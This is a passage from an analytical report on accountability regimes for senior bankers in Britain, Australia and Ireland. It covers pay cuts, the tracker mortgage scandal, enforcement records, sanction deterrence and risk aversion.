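The senior managers' figure is also hard to interpret, because firms disclose only the total for each group. In a team of ten with fixed pay of A$640,000 each, cuts worth 11% of fixed pay come to about A$700,000. One executive may have lost all of it, or each of the ten may have lost A$70,000. Firms must describe the main reasons for cuts, but the totals don't separate malus from clawback or show how many failures led to no cut. APRA encourages boards to record cases in which they considered a cut and decided against it, and those records would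 reveal more than the totals.

### Pay cuts in Britain

British banks were cutting bonuses before the SMCR began. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, firms reported nearly 400 material risk events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to reduce the variable pay of someone responsible. This is good evidence that firms will use powers to cut pay, but it does little to support naming executives, because the PRA could not confirm that the SMCR had increased these cuts. Rules on deferral and malus were older than the regime and covered many staff who were not senior managers.

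The evaluation found that firms considered senior managers' responsibilities when setting pay. They generally used a "balanced scorecard", in which those responsibilities are one factor among several, so a manager could neglect a responsibility and still score well on the other factors.

The connection looks even weaker in reports of misconduct. In the four and a half years or so to October 2020, the PRA received only 16 reports of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, and 104 against certified staff. Those totals include warnings, suspensions and dismissals as well as pay cuts. The periods don't match exactly, and a risk event need not involve a breach of a conduct rule. Even so, firms seem to have made many pay cuts without formally finding that anyone had broken the rules.

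The result may not carry over to Australia, where the FAR itself requires pay cuts. Britain's pay rules and its SMCR are in separate documents, and the PRA suggested in its evaluation that the link between them be made clearer. But an Australian board can also cut a bonus under CPS 511 because customers suffered, without deciding whether the executive breached the FAR. It would then not have to report a breach, and the published totals would look the same whether it had made the cut under CPS 511 or the FAR.

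### Raising salaries instead

Executives value a bonus less if they have to wait six years for it and may lose it, so they may ask for a higher salary. Malus and clawback don't apply to salary. If the chief executive in the example persuades her board to move A$1 million of her A$3 million bonus into fixed pay, her total pay stays the same, but the amount deferred under CPS 511 falls from A$1.8 million to A$1.2 million. If the board later halved the deferred amount, she would lose A$0.6 million instead of A$0.9 million.

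APRA's guide says that raising fixed pay to make up for a cut would be inconsistent with prudent practice. That guidance isn't enforceable by itself, and it concerns increases after a cut. Neither the FAR nor CPS 511 caps fixed pay or requires a firm to pay bonuses, so a board can move pay from bonuses to fixed pay before any cut.

So far there is little sign of a general shift towards fixed pay. In the disclosures that Guerdon Associates analysed, the median rise in average fixed pay was 4% for both chief executives and senior managers. At listed companies, where bonuses are largest, it was 3%. However, these figures cover a single year, and boards that expected CPS 511 could have raised salaries before it took effect.

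The larger gap is between types of institution. The average chief executive's variable pay is about A$5.8 million a year at listed companies, or 67% of total pay, but only about A$0.9 million, or 27%, at pension funds and mutuals. The threat of a cut to variable pay is therefore much weaker at a pension fund, even though the FAR treats its executives in the same way, so the regime has to rely more on disqualification there.

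Britain has recently given banks a reason to pay some staff more in salary and less in variable pay. Firms can now disregard certain pay rules for a risk-taker who earns up to £660,000 in total if no more than 33% of that is variable, according to Guerdon Associates' *Changes to Banking Remuneration Rules to better grow the economy*. The previous limit was £44,000 of variable pay. A bank can free someone on £600,000 from those rules by paying her at least £402,000 as salary, but this leaves less variable pay for the bank to cut if something goes wrong.

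## Ireland's framework after the tracker mortgage scandal

Ireland's accountability law grew out of a dispute over the interest rates on about 40,000 mortgages. The rate on a tracker mortgage is the European Central Bank's (ECB) main lending rate plus a fixed margin, for example 0.85 percentage points. If the ECB cuts its rate, the borrower's rate falls by the same amount, even if the lender's borrowing costs are rising.

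Tracker mortgages became popular in Ireland between 2003 and 2008. As interest rates rose from 2006, many borrowers switched to a fixed rate for a few years. Some had contracts that put them back on the tracker afterwards. The financial crisis pushed up the lenders' own borrowing costs, and all of them stopped offering trackers to new customers. Some also withheld trackers from existing customers who were entitled to return to one.

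The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Tracker Mortgage Examination Final Report* (2019) illustrates the damage with a borrower it calls Luke. When his fixed period ended in 2011, his lender moved him to a standard variable rate of 3.25% instead of a tracker rate of 2.1%, a difference of almost €2,900 a year on a debt of €250,000. Luke lost his job the same year. The lender decided in 2013 that he couldn't sustain the mortgage, and he sold the house in 2014. At the tracker rate, he would have qualified for a long-term repayment arrangement and kept his home. The lender later offered him €216,200, wrote off his remaining debt and offered him a new tracker mortgage.

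Most customers lost much less, and 57% received €10,000 or less. By the end of May 2019, lenders had identified about 40,100 affected accounts and paid €683 million in redress and compensation. Customers had lost 99 homes and 216 rental properties because of the lenders' failures. By July 2022, the totals had reached about 42,000 customers and €737 million, according to the record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2022).

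The Central Bank's industry-wide examination, which began in December 2015, identified about 33,000 affected accounts. Lenders added some 20,000 of those only after the regulator challenged their first counts.

Bank of Ireland's conduct was among the worst. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2022) describes how the bank read unclear contracts in its own favour for nine years, although the regulator had told it in 2010 that they were unclear. From 2011 it gave trackers back to some borrowers who complained, but kept others with identical documents on the higher rate because they had not complained. The bank admitted 81 breaches and paid a fine of €100.5 million, the largest the Central Bank had ever imposed.

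Fines on seven lenders totalled €279 million, according to The Irish Times' *Will Central Bank pursue other bankers as tracker inquiry finds against ex-PTSB* (2025). The Central Bank had pursued a case against only one individual to its conclusion.

### The firm first, then the person

Under the law at the time, the Central Bank could penalise a manager for a breach like this only by showing that he or she had "participated" in it. It first had to prove a case against the bank, then prove that the manager took part in the same breach. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) says this hurdle significantly complicates enforcement and conflicts with the principle that people should be accountable for their own actions.

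It also takes a long time. Bank of Ireland decided in October 2008 which borrowers to keep off trackers, and the case against the bank itself did not end until September 2022.

The one individual was David Guinane, a former chief executive of Permanent TSB (PTSB). Some of PTSB's contracts left it unclear whether borrowers coming off a fixed rate could return to their original margin. After internal legal advice, a colleague proposed offering it only to customers who asked for it. Guinane replied by email on 19 January 2009, "okay to that".

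PTSB admitted 42 breaches and settled in 2019. The Central Bank sent Guinane's case to an inquiry in November 2021, and in January 2025 the inquiry found that he had participated in one breach, of the duty to act fairly in customers' best interests. It did not find that he had been dishonest or intended harm. He received a reprimand and an €80,000 fine, but the Irish Financial Services Appeals Tribunal overturned the finding and both penalties in September 2026 (The Irish Times, *Former PTSB chief wins appeal over tracker mortgage sanction*, 2026). The inquiry had made "fundamental errors", according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank inquiry made 'fundamental errors' in former PTSB chief tracker mortgage* (2026). No banker therefore seems to have a penalty still in force for the tracker scandal.

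The participation test explains only part of this. The Central Bank began its industry-wide examination almost seven years after the email was sent, and the test did not cause that delay. The Irish Times reports that the regulator sometimes backed down when banks threatened to sue, until the government forced the issue in late 2017. Some observers, including former central bankers, thought that pursuing individuals over worse breaches that occurred after 2012 might have exposed the regulator's own shortcomings.

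Responsibility inside the bank was also unclear. The Law Society of Ireland's *Former PTSB chief involved in tracker breaches* reports that the inquiry said ultimate responsibility for PTSB's compliance lay with the board of its parent company, on which Guinane did not sit. Abolishing the participation test would not have settled whether he or someone at the parent company should have answered for the treatment of these borrowers, but a statement of responsibilities might have.

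### The 2018 culture review

In October 2017, the finance minister asked the Central Bank to report on the culture of the retail banks and on how to make them put customers first. The Central Bank examined the five main retail banks (AIB, Bank of Ireland, PTSB, Ulster Bank and KBC) with help from the Dutch central bank.

The reviewers concentrated on each bank's executive committee. They spent about 1,400 hours reading strategies, organisation charts and staff surveys, and traced roughly two recent decisions per bank in which the bank had to balance profit against customers' interests. They surveyed about 100 people at each bank, mostly the managers just below the executives, about how the executives led. They held 75 interviews of about 90 minutes each and sat in on more than 30 hours of executive meetings. Behavioural psychologists worked alongside the supervisors.

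All five banks were trying to pay more attention to customers, but the reviewers thought each still had much left to do. In one bank, many interviewees said more was needed but weren't sure what. Another interviewee said the industry's habit was to do what it had always done and then add a "customer impact assessment at the end".

Several executive committees spent most of their time on urgent problems left over from the crisis. Under pressure, some executives went back to giving orders instead of seeking other views. Managers kept sending operational decisions up to executives, who found it hard to delegate them, so the executives' agendas filled up. The reviewers also worried that the banks were overconfident because they measured their progress against how bad things had been in the crisis.

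These findings describe habits in 2018, and the report does not show who had kept borrowers off trackers in 2008. The reviewers looked at only one layer of management and did not assess whether the decisions they traced were good. They published only what the banks had in common. Each bank received its own findings privately and had to produce a plan to address them.

The same report recommended an Individual Accountability Framework (IAF). The Central Bank argued that deep cultural change was less likely without one. It wanted rules that would make clear who was responsible for what and lead managers to deal with problems before customers suffered.

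The culture review contributed to Ireland's law holding named executives accountable, but less directly than the order of events suggests. The report states that the reforms were already being developed before the reviews began, and that they drew on the tracker examination and on regimes in Britain, Australia and Malaysia. The Central Bank would probably have asked for the law anyway, but the review gave it an official occasion to do so and fresh evidence that the banks had not yet changed.

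Some of that evidence counts against relying on individual accountability alone. The reviewers criticised banks for expecting new executives to solve their problems, because behaviour also depends on the circumstances people work in. Making a named executive responsible does little to shorten an overloaded agenda. It could even push more decisions upward, since an executive who may be fined for a subordinate's mistake has a reason not to delegate. The Central Bank chose to address both executives' accountability and the circumstances people work in, and it promised more frequent and more intrusive supervision of the banks that could do customers the most harm.

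### The four parts

Parliament passed the law in 2023, five years after the recommendation.

| Part | Whom it covers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) | Senior posts at banks, some insurers and some investment firms | 1 July 2024 for executives, 1 July 2025 for non-executives |
| Conduct standards | People in listed posts at every regulated firm | 29 December 2023 |
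| Stronger fitness and probity rules | The same posts | 29 December 2023 |
| Direct enforcement | Individuals at every regulated firm | 2023 |

The SEAR closely follows the British system of statements, maps and prescribed responsibilities. Each senior post also has inherent responsibilities. The Central Bank can declare an "other responsibility", which the firm must assign to someone in a senior post. This is at least more open than creating unofficial responsibilities through guidance, which one respondent accused the PRA of doing. Anyone in a senior post must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area, a duty close to the British one.

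If the SEAR were applied to the January 2009 email, the wording of Guinane's reply would matter less, because an investigator would ask what the executive responsible for mortgages did to check that the policy was fair. Kian Caulwell of Mazars Ireland told the Irish Times that executives will now have to get advice on their compliance obligations as well as legal advice. Even if a lawyer might reasonably say that an ambiguous contract doesn't oblige a bank to offer the old margin, a compliance officer should have asked why the bank was offering it only to customers who rang up.

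The conduct standards require honesty, skill and care, cooperation with the regulator, fair treatment of customers and proper market conduct. In 2018 the Central Bank wanted them to bind all staff because, it argued, people at many levels often feel uneasy about how their firm is handling a problem. *The Individual Accountability Framework and Senior Executive Accountability Regime*, a June 2026 guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the final standards cover only people in "controlled functions", the key posts on the Central Bank's list. They are therefore narrower in coverage than the British conduct rules, which apply to nearly everyone. But the additional standards for senior people, such as controlling their part of the business effectively, apply even at firms too small or specialised for the SEAR.

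Ireland calls its vetting regime "fitness and probity". Since December 2011, firms have needed the Central Bank's written approval before filling the most senior posts. For people already in controlled functions, the old guidance only told firms to ask them once a year whether they knew the standards and were complying with them. Firms must now certify each year that everyone in these functions is fit and proper, including those the Central Bank approved. Ireland introduced this requirement less than three years before Britain proposed to scrap its own annual certificates.

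The fourth part removes the participation test. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Central Bank no longer has to find that a firm broke the rules before it acts against someone who works there. In Britain, the duty of responsibility still requires proof that the firm broke the rules, but the conduct rules do not. Irish managers have a defence if they acted reasonably in all the circumstances.

### Non-executive directors

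Ireland's SEAR covers every non-executive director of the firms within its scope, whereas Britain designates only some non-executives as senior managers, such as the chairs of the board and its main committees. McCann FitzGerald's *Individual Accountability* reports that the consultation raised concerns about how many people, particularly non-executives, the regime would cover. The Central Bank still included non-executives, but applied the regime to them a year later so that it could first learn from applying it to executives.

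The chairs have fairly specific jobs. A firm must give non-executives the prescribed responsibilities for overseeing pay policy, leading the board's work on culture, and protecting the independence of the audit, compliance and risk teams. One must also ensure that the whistleblowing procedures are independent and effective. If someone in compliance complains that the chief executive cut her budget as a punishment, the director responsible for that team's independence can't easily say that the whole board was responsible.

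Every ordinary non-executive director has the same inherent responsibility, "overseeing and monitoring the strategy and management of the firm". Suppose an Irish bank has four such directors, and none of them questions a plan to take borrowers off a cheap rate. Their statements of responsibilities would give an investigator no reason to single out one of them, so the old problem of collective responsibility would remain despite the extra paperwork. Each could also say, perhaps truthfully, that the board papers described the plan as a technical change to contracts.

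There is still a case for including non-executive directors, because their role is to question the executives, and leaving them out would imply that this duty belongs to someone else. It would be reasonable to hold a director accountable for seeing the complaints and raising nothing. But the regime adds most where a director has a specific task, and Britain gets most of that benefit by covering the chairs.

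### Fair procedures and the 2027 review

A wider regime also means that more people depend on the Central Bank to follow fair procedures, and the tribunal had found serious faults in those procedures before the SEAR began. In early 2024 it ruled on the case of a candidate, known as AB, whom the Central Bank had refused to approve for two posts on an investment fund's board. The tribunal found that the Central Bank had "denied fair procedures at every stage" (quoted in The Irish Times, 2026).

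The Central Bank of Ireland hired Andrea Enria, who had recently stepped down as the ECB's chief banking supervisor, to review its vetting, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank of Ireland taps ex-ECB banking watchdog chief to review vetting* (2024). It then overhauled its vetting system. After the High Court published a judgment in April 2026 explaining why it had refused to confirm a ban on a fund executive, the Central Bank also promised to review its enforcement regime, The Irish Times' *Central Bank to review enforcement regime after scathing High Court judgment* (2026) reports.

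These rulings concern the older vetting powers, so they don't show that the SEAR is unworkable. They do suggest that the participation test was not the only obstacle to imposing penalties that would survive an appeal. The Central Bank's investigations also have to be fair, which Parliament could not ensure by abolishing the test.

The Central Bank plans to review the SEAR and its list of senior posts in 2027, three years after the regime began. That would be a good time to ask whether ordinary non-executives belong in it, though they will have been covered for only about two years. Guinane's case took almost five years from the referral to the tribunal's decision, so the reviewers may have no completed SEAR cases to learn from.

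## Sanctions against individuals and how often they are used

British regulators have the widest choice of sanctions. They can fine a senior manager whatever amount they think appropriate, censure her publicly, withdraw her approval or ban her from some or all regulated work. They can also accept a manager's undertaking never to work in regulated finance again, which Iain Hunter of Wyelands gave alongside his fine. A milder sanction is to keep a manager in post but vary the terms of her approval. The FCA's *Enforcement data* shows that the regulator never did this without the manager's agreement in the two years to March 2026.

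Australian regulators rely mainly on disqualification because fines for individuals are so limited there. They can also accept court-enforceable undertakings. The Central Bank of Ireland can reprimand, fine or disqualify people. Under its older vetting powers, it can also issue a prohibition notice, which takes effect only if the person agrees in writing or the High Court confirms it (Caulfield, 2026, *Fitness And Probity Prohibition Notices Under The Spotlight*). A prohibition can be narrow, and may bar someone from one part of a job or require supervision or training.

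### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Britain also has a criminal offence, which grew out of the Commission's proposal to punish reckless management. It came into force on 7 March 2016 and carries up to seven years in prison or an unlimited fine, according to DAC Beachcroft. It covers senior managers at British banks, building societies and the investment firms that the PRA regulates. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

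1. The senior manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it.
2. The manager knew at the time that the decision might cause the institution to fail.
3. The manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position.
4. The decision did cause the failure.

No prosecutor appears to have brought a case under this section in more than ten years. On the day it took effect, an article in City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it "an unworkable paper tiger".

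Suppose a bank's executives decide in 2027 to double its commercial property lending, and the bank fails in 2031 after property prices fall by a third. To convict them, a jury would have to be sure that the 2027 decision caused the failure, rather than the crash or four years of later decisions. A manager who never asked what a crash would cost the bank could also plead ignorance, as the former UBS executives did. No case can be brought until a bank fails, and few British banks of any size have failed since 2016. The lack of prosecutions is therefore poor evidence of how carefully bankers behave.

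### The British record

Most of the figures on SMCR investigations come from freedom-of-information requests. In the regime's first year, the FCA opened investigations into two senior managers and 11 people who were or probably were certified staff, according to Compliance Monitor's *There are 13 investigations under the SMCR, reveals FCA*. By September 2020, it had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Four years later, it had opened 68 and closed 35, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*.

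One of the FCA's replies, the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, gives yearly figures for senior managers alone:

| Year | Investigations opened | Investigations closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024, part of the year | 1 | 16 |

The FCA dropped the SMCR allegations in two of the 32 closed cases before those cases closed. Of the other 30, 28 ended in no formal action, two in a fine or public censure, and none in a ban.

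HSF Kramer notes that the drop in 2024 fits the FCA's policy of taking on fewer cases and finishing them faster. The number then rose again. In the next set of figures, Ashurst counted seven senior managers, including three chief executives, among 45 individuals in newly opened cases. The FCA opened 23 more operations between June and December 2025, six of them concerning only individuals, according to Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026).

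The FCA's overall totals are much larger, but they include insider dealers, fraudsters and people who ran unauthorised businesses, so they are a poor measure of how often the FCA penalises a senior manager for managing badly. In the year to March 2026 it imposed 18 fines on individuals, worth £7.0 million, and 21 bans. At the end of that year it had 127 open operations involving 218 individuals.

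Linklaters, a law firm, estimates that the FCA is investigating the holders of about 0.02% of senior management posts at any given time, or one post in 5,000. This includes people whose cases began years ago. The investigations that the FCA closed in 2023–24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement* (2025). If senior managers' cases last that long and their number is steady, the FCA opens new cases against the holders of about 0.006% of posts a year.

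New cases are similarly rare. The FCA had 23 open investigations into senior managers when it replied. If those made up 0.02% of posts, there were about 115,000 posts, so the 11 or 12 new cases a year in 2022 and 2023 equalled about 0.01% of posts.

The risk at a big bank is probably higher, because the SMCR has covered tens of thousands of small firms since 2019. The PRA, which regulates only banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, opened investigations into six individuals in 2019–20. It supervised about 7,850 senior management posts, and some of the six may not have been senior managers, so the rate was at most about 0.08%, or one in 1,300.

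Firms also rarely report disciplining senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 16 notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, or one a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the number modest but found it hard to say what the right number would be. Confidential settlements shouldn't explain the low number, because a firm must report disciplinary action whatever it has agreed with the employee. But if a manager resigns before the firm issues a warning or cuts her pay, the firm has no disciplinary action to report.

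### The two Staley cases

In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter with allegations, some about its chief executive, Jes Staley. He tried to find out who had written it. The FCA and the PRA decided he had a conflict of interest and should have left the matter to the bank's compliance team. In 2018, in their first case under the regime, they fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

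Each regulator set its fine at 10% of his relevant annual income. The two fines totalled £917,800, which implies an income of about £4.6 million. A 30% discount for settling early reduced what he paid to about 14% of a year's income. Barclays' board also cut his 2016 bonus by £500,000, according to the Law Gazette.

The second case concerned Staley's friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In October 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter, approved by Staley, which said that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. In emails Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

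The FCA decided in 2023 to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to regulators' decisions. In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the tribunal agreed that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, and upheld the ban. According to the FCA's final notice, the ban covers senior management and other posts of significant influence, not every job in finance.

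The tribunal cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since refused to release deferred shares that he might otherwise have received. So when a bank cuts an executive's pay, it may also reduce the executive's fine. The final notice came almost six years after the letter.

### Cases that older rules would have allowed

Both cases against Staley concerned his own conduct. The Approved Persons Regime already required integrity, due skill and openness with regulators, so the FCA could have brought them without the SMCR. The old regime also required approved people in senior posts to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business followed the rules.

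| Person | Outcome | Main ground | Could regulators have used the older rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, 2018 | Fine | Lack of skill and care | Yes |
| Carlos Abarca, 2023 | Fine | No reasonable steps over a supplier | Probably, with more dispute about his role |
| Iain Hunter, 2024 | Fine and undertaking | Lack of care, no reasonable steps over controls | Probably |
| George Hambro, 2025 | Fine | Lack of skill and care | Yes |
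| Jes Staley, 2025 | Fine and ban | Lack of integrity, misleading the regulator | Yes |
| Howard Duckett, 2026 | Ban | Dishonesty | Yes |

The first five cases are formally based on the SMCR's conduct rules. Hunter's was only the third successful action against a senior manager under those rules, and the second about reasonable steps, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*. Hambro was not a senior manager, but Linklaters' *PRA Hambro Wyelands fine* explains that the basic conduct rules also apply to ordinary non-executives. The old regime's principles would have bound him too, because he would have needed the regulator's approval.

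The SMCR played very little part in Duckett's case. He was a senior manager at a debt management firm who did not tell the FCA that the High Court had disqualified him as a company director for ten years. He had told the court that a person who did not exist was to blame for an unrelated company's failings. The FCA banned him using powers that date from 2000.

In another 2026 case, the FCA decided that Carlos Fuenmayor had broken an old principle and the senior manager rule that replaced it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*. Both required him to disclose information to the regulator. The duty of responsibility is the rule that went furthest beyond the old regime, and Latham & Watkins wrote in March 2026 that the industry was still waiting for an instructive case on it.

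The SMCR still has some use in enforcement. In Abarca's case, the statement of responsibilities had already settled who was in charge of the supplier. But few cases depend on that kind of evidence. Of the 23 senior managers under investigation at the time of the FCA's reply, seven faced questions mainly about their honesty, integrity or reputation. The FCA listed only three under "senior manager failings" and another three under systems and controls.

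### Westpac and Xinja

A large test of Australia's BEAR began in December 2019, when APRA started investigating the bank Westpac. AUSTRAC, the financial crime agency, had accused Westpac of breaking money-laundering law. The bank later settled for A$1.3 billion over 23 million breaches, according to Coburn's *Westpac executives escape AML liability*. APRA passed some of its powers to ASIC to avoid duplicate investigations, then closed its own case in March 2021. APRA (2021) announced that it had found no evidence of a breach of BEAR.

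Coburn concluded that nobody at Westpac was accountable. The chief executive had resigned within days of AUSTRAC's allegations, but no regulator had sanctioned him. APRA's announcement does not explain the result in detail. BEAR had applied to Westpac for less than 18 months when the investigation began, and many of the breaches predated it. BEAR's narrow focus on prudential harm may also have mattered, since a bank of Westpac's size could pay A$1.3 billion without putting its depositors at risk.

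APRA did keep an enforceable undertaking in which Westpac named the executives and directors responsible for each part of the repairs. The bank also had to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it finished them. The undertaking let APRA press specific people about the repairs, even though it had nobody to punish for the failure.

In 2025 APRA disqualified two directors of Xinja, a small online bank, from being accountable persons at any bank. They had failed in their duties to ensure that Xinja had effective capital and to be open with APRA about it. *From theory to enforcement* (Nixon, McInnes and colleagues, 2025) describes the disqualifications as the first under the FAR. But the conduct belongs to the BEAR period, because Xinja announced in December 2020, more than three years before the FAR began, that it would return its deposits and close. BEAR suited this case better than Westpac's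 because a shortage of capital directly threatens a bank's soundness.

### The Irish ban that a court refused to confirm

In February 2022 the Central Bank of Ireland issued a one-year prohibition notice to the chief executive of a fund management company. He did not agree to it, so the regulator had to ask the High Court to confirm it. According to the Central Bank's *Central Bank statement on High Court judgment* (2026), the court heard the case in December 2022, told the parties its decision in May 2025 and published its judgment on 17 April 2026, more than three years after the hearing.

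RTÉ reports that the judge upheld the regulator's decision to open and conduct the investigation, but found "many breaches" of the executive's right to fair procedures. The judge set the notice aside, declined to send the case back for another attempt and awarded the executive his legal costs, according to *High Court strikes down Central Bank sanction over ‘serious errors’* (Gallagher, 2026). The ruling therefore leaves unsettled whether the executive was fit for the job.

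Ireland's 2023 accountability law has since added safeguards to these investigations. The person who decides on a prohibition now comes from a panel of Central Bank staff and outside experts. New guidance on how they decide took effect on 30 July 2026, but the judgment did not address the guidance's core questions, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Feedback statement to CP166* (2026). The courts have not yet tested most of the new process.

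### Why a ban outweighs a fine

The expected loss from a sanction is its probability multiplied by its cost. Suppose an executive earns £800,000 a year and plans to work for ten more years. Her new payments system is behind schedule, but if she skips the last round of tests, she can launch on time and get a £50,000 bonus. Suppose also that skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious failure by 10 percentage points, and that regulators penalise the responsible executive after one in 20 such failures. Skipping the tests then raises her chance of a penalty by 0.5 percentage points.

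For an executive who earns £800,000 a year, a fine of 15% of her income, less a 30% discount for settling, would cost £84,000. If the regulator banned her instead, she could earn £250,000 a year outside finance, so she would lose £550,000 a year for ten years.

| | Fine | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to her | £84,000 | £5.5 million |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | £420 | £27,500 |
| Chance needed to cancel out the £50,000 bonus | About 60% | About 0.9% |

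These figures are invented and exclude interest, but the gap between the columns is wide enough that it would remain under other reasonable assumptions. A fine of this size could deter her only if she were more likely than not to pay it.

Putting Linklaters' 0.02% or the 0.01% yearly rate into this table would be a mistake, because both are averages across all senior managers, most of whom have had no serious failure in their area. She needs to know how much more likely a penalty becomes if she skips the tests.

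However, regulators seem to use bans mainly against people they consider dishonest or reckless. Abarca, whose failings were the closest to hers, received a fine but no ban. A careless executive therefore faces an outcome closer to the first column, plus any harm a published finding does to her chances of another job. If no bank would hire her for three years, that alone would cost her £1.65 million.

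Some bans also do little harm to the executive. Staley was 68 when the tribunal ruled and had left Barclays in 2021. He probably lost more from the fine and the loss of his deferred shares than from the ban.

An investigation can harm a manager even if it ends without a penalty. Mark Turner of the consultancy Kroll told City AM that legal costs could exceed any eventual fine, and that long investigations can damage careers without evidence of wrongdoing. But the threat of investigation only deters carelessness if careless managers are much more likely to be investigated than careful ones; otherwise it just makes the job less attractive.

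### Whether few cases mean failure

Critics have treated the low numbers as evidence that the regime doesn't work. Ben Blackett-Ord, chief executive of the consultancy Bovill, argued in 2020 that the FCA was closing too many cases without action for the low numbers to be a sign of successful deterrence. Susan Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said in 2024 that the FCA was "still dropping the ball".

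Regulators respond, according to Latham & Watkins, that the regime has succeeded more as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That could be right. If naming executives led all of them to run their tests, there would be few failures and therefore few cases, but there would also be few cases if regulators were timid or short of evidence. Blackett-Ord's point about closed cases doesn't settle the question either, since we can't learn anything from those cases about managers who behaved well because they feared an investigation.

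Cases where a firm has broken the rules are more useful to look at, because prevention has already failed. The FCA fined 16 firms in the year to March 2025 and seven in the following year. Some of the managers responsible had presumably taken reasonable steps, and some breaches will have happened before the SMCR covered the firm. Still, it would be surprising if hardly any senior managers had fallen short in ten years of such cases, so the critics have the better argument on enforcement.

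The regime could still prevent problems through supervisors, who can press a named manager without proving anything against her. Fear of sanctions could also deter executives, depending on how likely they think sanctions are. An executive who thinks her chance of a ban is 5% when it is really 0.5% will be more cautious than the real risk warrants, at least until she sees the figures. The PRA reported in 2020 that the "initial nervousness" about the regime had faded as people became familiar with it. That should help recruitment, but it could weaken a deterrent that relies on very few cases.

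## Defensive record-keeping and risk aversion

Fear of sanctions may lead an executive to test a new system properly, but it may also lead her to refuse a sound project or spend her time collecting evidence for her own defence. If a project fails, she can lose her bonus, job and reputation, while most of the gain from a success goes to customers and shareholders. The regulator also judges her after the failure, using whatever evidence of her decision survives.

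### A sound project that she would refuse

Suppose a bank's head of operations is considering new software to block fraudulent payments. It has a 95% chance of working and saving the bank and its customers £20 million. If it fails, it will block genuine payments for several days and cost the bank and its customers £40 million. The expected benefit is £17 million, so she ought to approve it.

But success would add only £20,000 to her bonus, while failure would cost her an average of £500,000 in lost bonuses, legal fees and damage to her career. That average includes cases where nobody penalises her. Her expected gain is £19,000 and her expected loss is £25,000, so she does better by refusing.

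She could improve her position in two ways, each costing the bank £200,000. More tests would cut the chance of failure to 3%. A consultants' report endorsing the plan would leave the chance at 5%, but it would help her argue that she took reasonable steps, which would cut her average loss to £200,000 if a failure occurred.

| Choice | Expected value to the bank and its customers | Expected value to her |
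|---|---|---|
| Refuse | £0 | £0 |
| Approve as planned | £17.0m | −£6,000 |
| Approve after more tests | £18.0m | £4,400 |
| Approve with a consultants' report | £16.8m | £9,000 |

She would choose the report, although it is the worst of the three ways to approve the software.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on the regulator giving her no credit for the tests. If the tests cut her loss after a failure as much as the report did, they would be worth £13,400 to her, and she would choose them instead. The TSB case suggests that regulators do judge more than the paperwork, because the PRA fined Carlos Abarca despite the consultants' reports.

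Her bonus also affects her decision. If she earned £100,000 for a success, approving the software as planned would be worth £70,000 to her. Excessive caution is therefore most likely when the people who benefit, such as fraud victims or borrowers with short credit histories, have no say in her pay.

Refusing the software carries some risk for the executive, because a regulator could later ask why she turned it down while fraud was rising. But customers who lose money to fraud seldom know that their bank rejected a better system, so they are unlikely to complain about it.

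Incentives may also change how risky a project looks. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) describes experiments in which commercial bank loan officers assessed loans under different pay schemes. Strong performance incentives led them to put more effort into screening loans and to lend more profitably, though deferring their pay weakened the effect. Under more permissive schemes, they rated loans as less risky. An executive who fears blame might likewise come to sincerely believe that the software is dangerous. However, the experiments varied pay, not liability to a regulator.

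### When accountability improves thinking

The standard psychological review of how people reason when they expect to have to justify themselves is Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). It covers the conditions under which this expectation reduces bias or makes it worse. Timing is one of the most important. People tend to think harder and look for objections if they learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain their reasoning. If they have already committed to a choice, they put most of their effort into defending it.

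In one experiment on a legal case, participants remembered the evidence better when they expected to explain their judgment to someone whose views they didn't know. They also didn't give extra weight to whatever they had read first. When people know what their audience thinks, they often move towards its view. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answer to over more accurate information.

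Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The ones that do, he said, make people answerable to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Before a decision, the regimes come fairly close to this. The head of operations knows in advance that a regulator may examine how she decided, and the reasonable steps standard concerns her process more than the result. After she signs the approval, the conditions are much worse. If the software starts blocking genuine payments in its second week, the reasonable step may be to switch it off. But that would mean admitting that her approval was a mistake, so she may persuade herself that the complaints reflect temporary early problems. Supervisors could reduce this problem by asking the bank to have someone else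 review the launch.

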